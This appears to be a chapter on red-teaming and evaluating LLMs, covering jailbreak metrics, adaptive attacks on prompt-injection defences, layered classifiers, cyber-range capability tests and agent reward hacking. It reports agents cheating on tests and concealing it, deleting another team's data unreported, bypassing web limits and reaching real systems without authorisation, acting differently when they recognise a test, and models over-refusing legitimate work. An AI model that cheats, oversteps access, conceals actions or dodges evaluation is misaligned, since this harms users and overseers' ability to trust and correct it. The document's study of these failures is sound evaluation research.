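If an attack program uses a judge to choose its prompts and the same judge scores the results, the program may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes without the researchers intending it. HarmBench therefore provides a second classifier for developing attacks and reserves the main one for the final score. This only partly solves the problem, because the two classifiers made 51 and 41 mistakes on the human-labelled answers and shared 26 of them. Shared mistakes can also benefit defenders. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence with an output filter similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because the judge will tend to miss the same harmful answers as the filter.

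### Comparing success rates across studies

Published success rates for GCG on Llama 2 Chat range from 2% to 84%. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons between such figures are meaningless, sometimes even within a single paper.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a paper that compared GCG with Generation Exploitation, an attack that changes only the settings that control how a model picks its words. The paper reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation. But GCG got one answer per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392 (eight at each of 49 settings) and submitted the most harmful-looking one to the judge. With that many attempts, a request with a 1% chance of success per answer succeeds at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to testing a new medicine by comparing two-year survival with one treatment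 to three-year survival with another.

They also tested how well an attacker could do just by repeating a request. They sent 160 requests to Llama 2 Chat unchanged, 50 times each, at a setting that made its choice of words unusually random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study with about 50 attempts per request, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88%, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that anyone proposing a jailbreak that uses many attempts should first show that it beats sending the plain request equally often.

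Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64%, while the layered-fiction attack scored 32%. When the researchers cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one and gave the fiction attack five answers instead of one, the fiction attack won by 66% to 16%.

The requests themselves may not measure what they should. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a collection of supposedly forbidden requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it raises a model's attack success rate (ASR), even though the model has not failed.

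Mazeika and colleagues' solution, HarmBench, standardises the requests, answer length and judge, which makes its results easier to compare than results from separate papers. It does not ensure that the judge is equally accurate on every model and attack, which Chouldechova and colleagues also require. They still allow comparisons, but ask researchers to define exactly what they are measuring, give each attack comparable opportunities, and report the judge's errors separately for each model and method. Few papers meet these conditions, so ranking two attacks from different papers is usually weak evidence of which is more effective. A large difference found with the same test set, the same number of attempts and a checked judge is much better evidence.

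### Refusing too much

Defended image classifiers make more mistakes on ordinary images than undefended ones do. The equivalent problem for an LLM is over-refusal, or refusing legitimate requests. A red team that reports only the attack success rate (ASR) can't distinguish a model that refuses everything from one that refuses only harmful requests.

No single test covers everything people use an LLM for, so it is hard to measure how much usefulness a model loses when it is trained to resist attacks. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model this way, and it scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of knowledge and conversation, while a similar model without the training scored 6.5. But a general test may contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous, which an overcautious model is most likely to refuse.

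Over-refusal is a particular problem in computer security, because defenders ask for the same tools as attackers. For example, a port scanner finds a network's open ports, the points where it accepts connections, which a company may want to close and an attacker may use to get in. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, handles this by scoring the request and the response separately.

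Graders first score how harmful the request is, before they see the model's answer. Otherwise a dangerous answer would make the request look malicious, and a harmless answer would make it look innocent. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. Someone who receives an explanation still has to write the program and find a target, while someone who receives a working program only has to aim it. The two scores together give a severity:

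| The user's request | The model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check my own code | A working scanner | Medium (P2) |
| Attack a named target | The same scanner | Critical (P0) |
| A legitimate security question | A refusal | Also a failure |

Graders score the whole conversation, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool count as providing the tool. They also ignore cover stories, such as a claim to be a professional tester. To find over-refusal, Scale writes four versions of a prompt on the same topic and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

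HarmBench's formula scores an answer the same way regardless of who seems to be asking. Scale's scheme takes the request into account, but it needs more human judgment. A capable attacker can also pose as a defender, since a criminal's request may contain exactly the same words as a security team's.

In September 2026, Scale gave six models 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The worst, an open-weight model, gave harmful and usable answers to 44% of them. Every closed model from a leading company stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. The low rates are encouraging with respect to misuse, but testers would also need results on legitimate questions to know how much help those two models withheld from defenders.

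### Closed models that change

Anyone can download a defended image classifier from RobustBench and attack the same weights years later, but companies often update their LLMs without announcing it. If a second team then gets a lower ASR, it can't tell whether the company fixed the weakness, the first team's judge was wrong, or the difference was due to chance.

Rando and colleagues add that a commercial product often has filters before and after the model. An outsider who sees a refusal may not know which part produced it. The company may also replace one part without renaming the model.

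Closed judges cause the same trouble. If GPT-4 scored the answers in a paper and OpenAI later updates or withdraws that version, nobody can score new answers in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues trained an open classifier partly for this reason. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed models altogether, both because they change and because sending harmful text to these services for judging often got the researchers' accounts suspended.

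### Checks that need no judge

For some attacks, a program can again check the result exactly, as HarmBench does for copyrighted text. A judge would struggle to tell an attempt to copy a novel from an imitation of its style, so the program splits the model's answer into overlapping chunks and compares their digital fingerprints with those of the original. The attack succeeds only if the text matches closely. Attack success rates are lower for copyright than for other behaviours, partly because an attempt that fails to reproduce the text doesn't count.

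Exact checks are possible more often in tests of agents, because an agent's actions leave a record. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, gives an agent simulated tools such as email and a bank account, and plants instructions in the text the agent reads. After each run, a program inspects the simulated accounts, for example to see whether an email went out. An agent that mentions the planted instruction but does not follow it has resisted the attack. A separate check records whether the agent finished the user's task, so an agent can't get a perfect result by refusing to work.

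These checks cover only the outcomes that testers specified in advance. Suppose the planted instruction is to transfer money, but the agent instead tells the user that the attacker's account is the right one to pay. A program that looks only for a transfer would record a failed attack. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, attackers usually had to make the agent act and also hide what it had done. A program can check whether a message was marked as read, but a judge must still decide whether the agent's reply would mislead its user.

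## Retesting defences against attackers who adapt

A low attack success rate can mean that a defence is strong, or that nobody tried to get around it. Vision researchers learned to tell the difference by using adaptive attacks, which are designed by someone who knows how the defence works. These attacks broke most of the defences the researchers retested. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues complained that people who propose defences for LLMs had largely stopped using them. Some replay a fixed list of prompts that worked on older models. Others run a general-purpose attack such as GCG with little compute and don't adjust it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in computer vision a decade earlier.

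### Training on fresh attacks

Adversarial training is the vision defence that has held up best. In ordinary training, developers adjust a network's weights, θ, to make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues made the loss small on the worst altered version of each image:

min over θ of E[ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker finds the change δ within the bound that most raises the loss for image x with label y. In the outer part, the developer chooses the weights that minimise this worst loss, averaged (E) over the training images. No one can compute the inner maximum exactly, so developers approximate it with PGD.

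Every time the weights change, the worst δ may change too, so the program has to run PGD again for each batch of images. With seven PGD steps, one update of the weights takes eight gradient computations instead of one. If developers saved computation by preparing the adversarial examples in advance, the network would learn to resist only those, and a new run of PGD would soon find others.

LLM developers often train on attacks collected in advance, partly because methods such as GCG take so long to produce fresh ones during training. OpenAI's training against GPT-Red is an exception. But even fresh attacks cover only what the attacking program can produce. Training an LLM against GCG's jumbled suffixes, for example, does not expose it to attacks that use a persuasive story. In vision, the formula defines the full set of permitted changes, and PGD searches that set well.

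### Why a certificate needs a bound

Adversarial training proves nothing about attacks that PGD missed. Randomised smoothing, another vision defence, does come with a proof. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the winning label gets a share p of the votes (more than half), no change shorter than

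R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Length here means the overall distance between the two images (the ℓ2 norm), and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. On a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, that would allow an attacker to change every value by about 1.5/255, or a single value by about a third of its range. (The developer estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.)

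The proof works because noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, so the votes on one image limit the possible votes on the other. As the images get further apart, the overlap shrinks and this limit weakens, so the guarantee holds only up to a certain distance.

A guarantee like this is little help against jailbreaks. A developer might prove that a model will still refuse a certain request after any three characters change, but the attacker can write a completely different prompt. Rando and colleagues see little hope of building LLM defences on principled foundations. They list what developers use instead: training on known attacks, training against disturbances to the model's internal numbers, separate filters, and random changes to the prompt. None of these provides a formal guarantee of security, so developers can assess them only by attacking them.

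### Twelve LLM defences retested

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences of four kinds:

- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to prevent harmful answers.
- Three train the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
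- Four are filters that label text as safe or unsafe: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Two, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker, all of which propose a text, see how well it works, keep the best attempts and revise them. The first was a gradient attack based on GCG, which they ran only against RPO. The second was an LLM trained by reinforcement learning, with five tries per session and 32 sessions for each case. The third was a search program in which one LLM wrote eight new variations at a time and another scored the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers picked the attackers they thought most likely to succeed, and they checked the successful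 attacks by hand.

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the search program succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The learning attacker beat RPO 98% of the time and Circuit Breakers every time. More than 90% of attacks got past three of the filters, and 71% got past PIGuard. Information about the defence also helped the attacker. Against MELON on one model, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking LLM had no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when it had the design.

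Stopping the test early would also have been misleading, because the learning attacker did badly against Data Sentinel at first, then improved suddenly after it found a few attempts that partly worked.

The next table compares the defences on two models, using AgentDojo's simulated agent tasks. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
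|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a new defence that did nothing could have got a perfect score when tested on that model with that attack.

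PIGuard did best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks, so some of its resistance may come from blocking too much. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. Their results for GPT-5 Mini are less clear, since Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. However, they ran the search only once per scenario, and its results vary a lot from run to run.

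### People against the search program

In 29 scenarios, both the search program and the contest participants attacked the same combination of model and defence. The program succeeded in 69% of them. At least one participant succeeded in all 29, although the organisers had disguised the models' names and had not told participants that a defence might be in place.

This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the program had one run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. The results are a good reason to include people in a test, but they do not show that a typical attacker beats the program.

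Most individual submissions failed. MELON reduced the share that succeeded against a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. It made no such difference on GPT-5, and submissions succeeded more often against several of the other defences than against the undefended model.

### Layers that raise the attacker's costs

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. Their records suggest that a single defence adds little work. When the search succeeded against Gemini, it typically needed 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. They still think filters are worth having, because filters stop unsophisticated attackers.

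Companies that combine several safeguards hope to make attacks much harder still. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first such system, in which one filter checks the user's prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both filters on synthetic examples generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. An attacker has to get past both filters and the model's own training to refuse.

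Anthropic kept attacking its own system, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could disguise an answer so that a filter reading it without the question would miss the harm. The next version therefore read the question and answer together. These disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a hard science test under normal conditions, but 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks.

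Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so the latest version starts with a probe, a linear classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system blocks the answer. In a month of trials on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the original version.

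Anthropic paid outside testers to try to make each version answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to at least six of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Relative computing cost |
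|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 |
| One filter that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28 |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is clear, but the fall in vulnerabilities is less certain because the counts are small. If the newest version were no better than the oldest, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none.

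Testers in the bounty programme spent about 1,700 hours on the newest version without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a single attack that gets the model to answer all eight questions. They had not found one for the previous version either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result for the newest version therefore depends partly on who tested it.

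### Hours and dollars

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests about biological weapons, the experts jailbroke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

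Progress was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their safeguards. It found almost no link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

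Hours of expert work are a poor measure of a defence's strength once a program can do the work. In February 2026 AISI described Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a fully automated method that needs to know only whether the system blocked each request. AISI believes it was the first automated attack to beat Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. The attack took roughly 660,000 queries and cost about $330. That many queries set off many alarms, so a company that looks for patterns across queries, as well as checking each one, has a good chance of noticing the attack.

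FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measures the cost of an attack in money. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts on each of four models. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as explosives or cyberattacks.

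| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

These results are strong evidence against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed an easy test, but much weaker evidence about the other two models. Timm and colleagues deliberately excluded adaptive attacks, which are revised after seeing the target's response. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) acknowledges that a pass is "not a certificate of safety". The omission matters most for well-defended models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), which tried automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests, found that fixed disguises had almost stopped working and that most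 of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks.

The same question applies to repairs. In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic put the model back on general release on 1 July with a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks the technique in "over 99% of cases". That is a good result against a known technique, but it does not show how well the classifier would work against someone trying to get around it.

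### Failing less often and never failing

These results fit the distinction Rando and colleagues draw between average-case and worst-case robustness. The average case has clearly improved on the best-defended systems, where attacks that used to take minutes now take hours and most fixed jailbreaks fail. The worst case shows little sign of the same progress. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the attacks worked about equally well on the system that took 10 minutes to break and the one that took seven hours.

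Which of the two matters more depends on the attacker. A company that wants to stop thousands of casual misusers benefits from any increase in the effort an attack takes, since most of them will give up. A determined group needs only one success. It can also reuse a universal jailbreak or share it, so nobody has to spend the seven hours again until the company finds and blocks the attack. The company can never block it if the model's weights are public.

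AISI argues that safeguards are worth strengthening even if they can still be broken. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so a dangerous ability will eventually be available from some poorly defended model. Good safeguards on the leading models delay this and give governments and others time to prepare. An improvement from 10 minutes to seven hours is useful for this purpose, but only if the other leading models improve too, because an attacker who can break Grok 4.5 for $58 does not need to spend $14,000 on Claude.

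### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Developers can also defend against prompt injection by assuming that the attacker will fool the model and restricting what the model can do next. In "plan-then-execute" designs such as CaMeL, the agent decides which tools to use before it reads any untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the notes from Monday's meeting and email them to a colleague. The assistant decides in advance to search for the notes, look up the colleague's address and send one email. If the notes contain a planted instruction to delete a file, the assistant can't carry it out because the plan has no step that deletes files.

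Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their search because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. This guarantee is the closest LLM security comes to a certificate. It doesn't require a bound on what the attacker writes, because the plan limits the agent's actions.

The guarantee covers only the choice of actions. An attacker who controls the notes can still put false information in them, and the assistant will send it on. The design also doesn't suit tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads, such as "do whatever my manager asks in this email". Nasr and colleagues say that such defences work for a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce an agent's usefulness. They suggest testing these defences on tasks where untrusted text has some legitimate influence over what the agent does, because an attack there has a chance of working.

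## Testing for dangerous abilities and for the model's own conduct

An image classifier does one job, which its developers choose before training. LLM developers train a model on text about nearly everything and then have to find out what it can do. They therefore test whether it could give real help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack. They also test how an agent behaves on an ordinary task when nobody is attacking it, including whether it cheats, exceeds its permissions or misleads its user. Vision researchers hardly had to consider either question.

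### Why testers remove the safeguards

If a red team asks a model for help with a weapon and the model refuses, the team learns about the safeguard but not whether the model could have helped. If it could, anyone who finds a jailbreak or removes the refusals by fine-tuning can still use that ability.

Some companies also release one model with different levels of protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released under two names. Fable is available to everyone and blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. A tester who judged the model's ability by Fable's answers would underestimate what Mythos users can get from it.

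Testers who want to measure a model's ability use a version with fewer safeguards, because refusals could also affect the score. In a simulated covert influence campaign, Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" variant of Claude Opus 5.5, which had received less safety training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the variant was more capable than Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

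Anthropic compares the results with thresholds it set in advance. A model reaches the first chemical and biological threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

### Uplift over a search engine

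Brown and colleagues measured uplift, the extra help an attacker gets from a model, by comparing a strong model with a weaker one. Uplift over a search engine is how much better people do when they have the model as well as the internet:

uplift = average score with the model and the internet − average score with the internet alone

To measure it, researchers assign people to two groups at random, so that the groups are similar to begin with.

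OpenAI published a trial of this kind in early 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. Everyone worked on tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the accuracy of their answers out of 10. Biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

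That does not mean there was no uplift. Suppose that the scores in each group of 25 had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The difference between two such groups would then have a standard error of

2.5 × √(2/25) ≈ 0.7 points

A trial of this size would reliably detect only a true uplift of about 2 points or more, so the biologists' result is compatible with no uplift or with one well above 0.88 points. Because the participants wrote answers and did no laboratory work, the trial could not show whether they would have succeeded in practice. GPT-4 is also much weaker than the models of 2026, so the result is a poor guide to current risks.

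Human trials are slow, so testers often use expert judgement instead. Oathout and colleagues run the model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, then ask cybersecurity experts whether what it built is dangerous. This method has no control group, so the experts have to guess how far a user would have got with a search engine.

### The Zero Energy cyber range

Cyberattacks are easier to test than biological ones because testers can let a model carry out the whole attack on a simulated network. The UK institute AISI calls these networks cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network with a planted way in.

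AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a harder range, which has stronger security and no planted route. The range simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off.

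| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

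Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of ability, though a model with a 78% success rate would still have about a 5% chance of such a run (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The limits of the simulation matter more. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was monitoring the network and responding, so the test does not show whether the models could have escaped detection. The simulated network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, like that of an intruder who had already gained some access. In the next version, AISI plans to test starts from outside and inside the network separately.

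AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". A success proves that a model can do the task under those conditions, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

Designing and securing the range's network took five months. Some reports compare this with the model's five hours, but the test doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed. It measured what the models could do alone, not how much they could help a human attacker.

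The results support OpenAI's decision to give GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cybersecurity risk rating, "Critical". OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users.

### When cheating looks like ability

The models had no internet access during the Zero Energy test, which removed one way of cheating. In other tests, cheating has badly inflated measures of ability. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited the records of all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated by searching the web for published solutions and reading the answers from files in the testing system.

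Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under a stricter prompt. The method of cheating also changed, from searching the web to probing the testing system.

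If an agent passes a test by stealing the answers, testers have to discard that pass when measuring what the model can do, but count it when assessing the model's conduct, because the agent may take similar shortcuts in real use.

### Gray Swan's test of ordinary tasks

Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means passing the check on a task while violating the task's purpose. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the company that runs the Arena contests, measures how often agents cheat in this way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent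 had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

The table gives the average share of runs in which some of the 20 models cheated.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
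| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Differences this large are unlikely to be chance, and all the models faced the same scenarios. But an average can hide a problem concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheats every time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, the same score as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The second model's cheating would be harder to predict, but the first model would be much worse for a user whose work resembled the one bad scenario.

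The boundary between cheating and using the available tools is not always clear. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to play chess as a test of "your ability". The model secretly used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, the model used the program in none of five attempts. The test was very small, but it suggests that the model had understood the original wording differently from the testers. That would not excuse its failure to mention the chess program in its final report.

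To avoid relying on a judge, testers can build the opportunity to cheat into the task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks, and a program can detect when an agent takes one, much as AgentDojo checks whether an email was sent. The program can miss shortcuts that nobody planted, so it may undercount cheating. AISI also treated its counts as lower bounds when it used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own cyber tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in those tests cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

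Testing agents one at a time may also understate the problem. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any work by others. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejection did not stop the spread, since 34% still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject the cheat. An agent with a low score in Gray Swan's scenarios might therefore behave worse in a team.

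### Unintended actions on real websites

Some misconduct came to light because tests touched the real world. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action that Claude took:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
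- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House, and described the real-world impact as minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic withheld many details to protect the organisations involved, so outsiders cannot check its assessment.

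Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than four earlier incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for further cases, which began with a scan of 481 million records that picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no other incidents as serious. A search this large can find conduct that nobody thought to test for, but a Claude reviewer may overlook the same things as the Claude agent it is checking.

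In July 2026 AISI had a similar incident while testing Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or services the target relies on.

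The testers were measuring the model's ability and weren't trying to make it misbehave, but the test also produced evidence about its conduct. After these disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own behaviour from "very low" to "low".

### When a model recognises the test

An image classifier can distinguish test photographs from those taken in use only by differences in the pictures themselves. An LLM is trained on text about AI safety tests, and an LLM agent may recognise a test from invented company names, an unusually convenient chance to cheat, or instructions that sound like an exam. This ability, called evaluation awareness, matters for safety if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

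AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. The figure does not show that the model concluded it was being evaluated or that it changed its behaviour. To know whether the model can tell tests from real work, researchers would also need to know how often it considers this possibility in ordinary use. If that rate were also 96%, considering the possibility would not help the model distinguish the two.

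The finding does mean that testers can no longer assume that a model takes their scenario as real, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Let s be the share of test runs in which a model believes it is in a test, a its rate of cheating in those runs, and b its rate when it believes the task is real. The test measures

s · a + (1 − s) · b

while the people who use the model mostly experience b. If s is 0.96, a is 7% and b is 34%, the test gives a cheating rate of about 8%, less than a quarter of the rate in real use. If a and b are equal, recognising the test makes no difference, however often it happens.

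The values of 7% and 34% come from a quick, tentative experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, this fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate of cheating went from 57% to 53%. Comparing runs with and without the line is a direct way to look for a change in behaviour, but the experiment covered only one task. The line may also have revealed what the testers cared about, as Hoang's definition did in the chess test. The 34% is not a true value for b, because the model may have suspected a test without being told.

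Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity review each record of an automated behaviour test, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 in 43% of records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these figures do not show how the choices changed or by how much. The objection is fair because the change could go in either direction. If the model became more careful, the test overstates its safety, but a model that thinks its targets are imaginary may become more reckless, in which case the test understates its safety.

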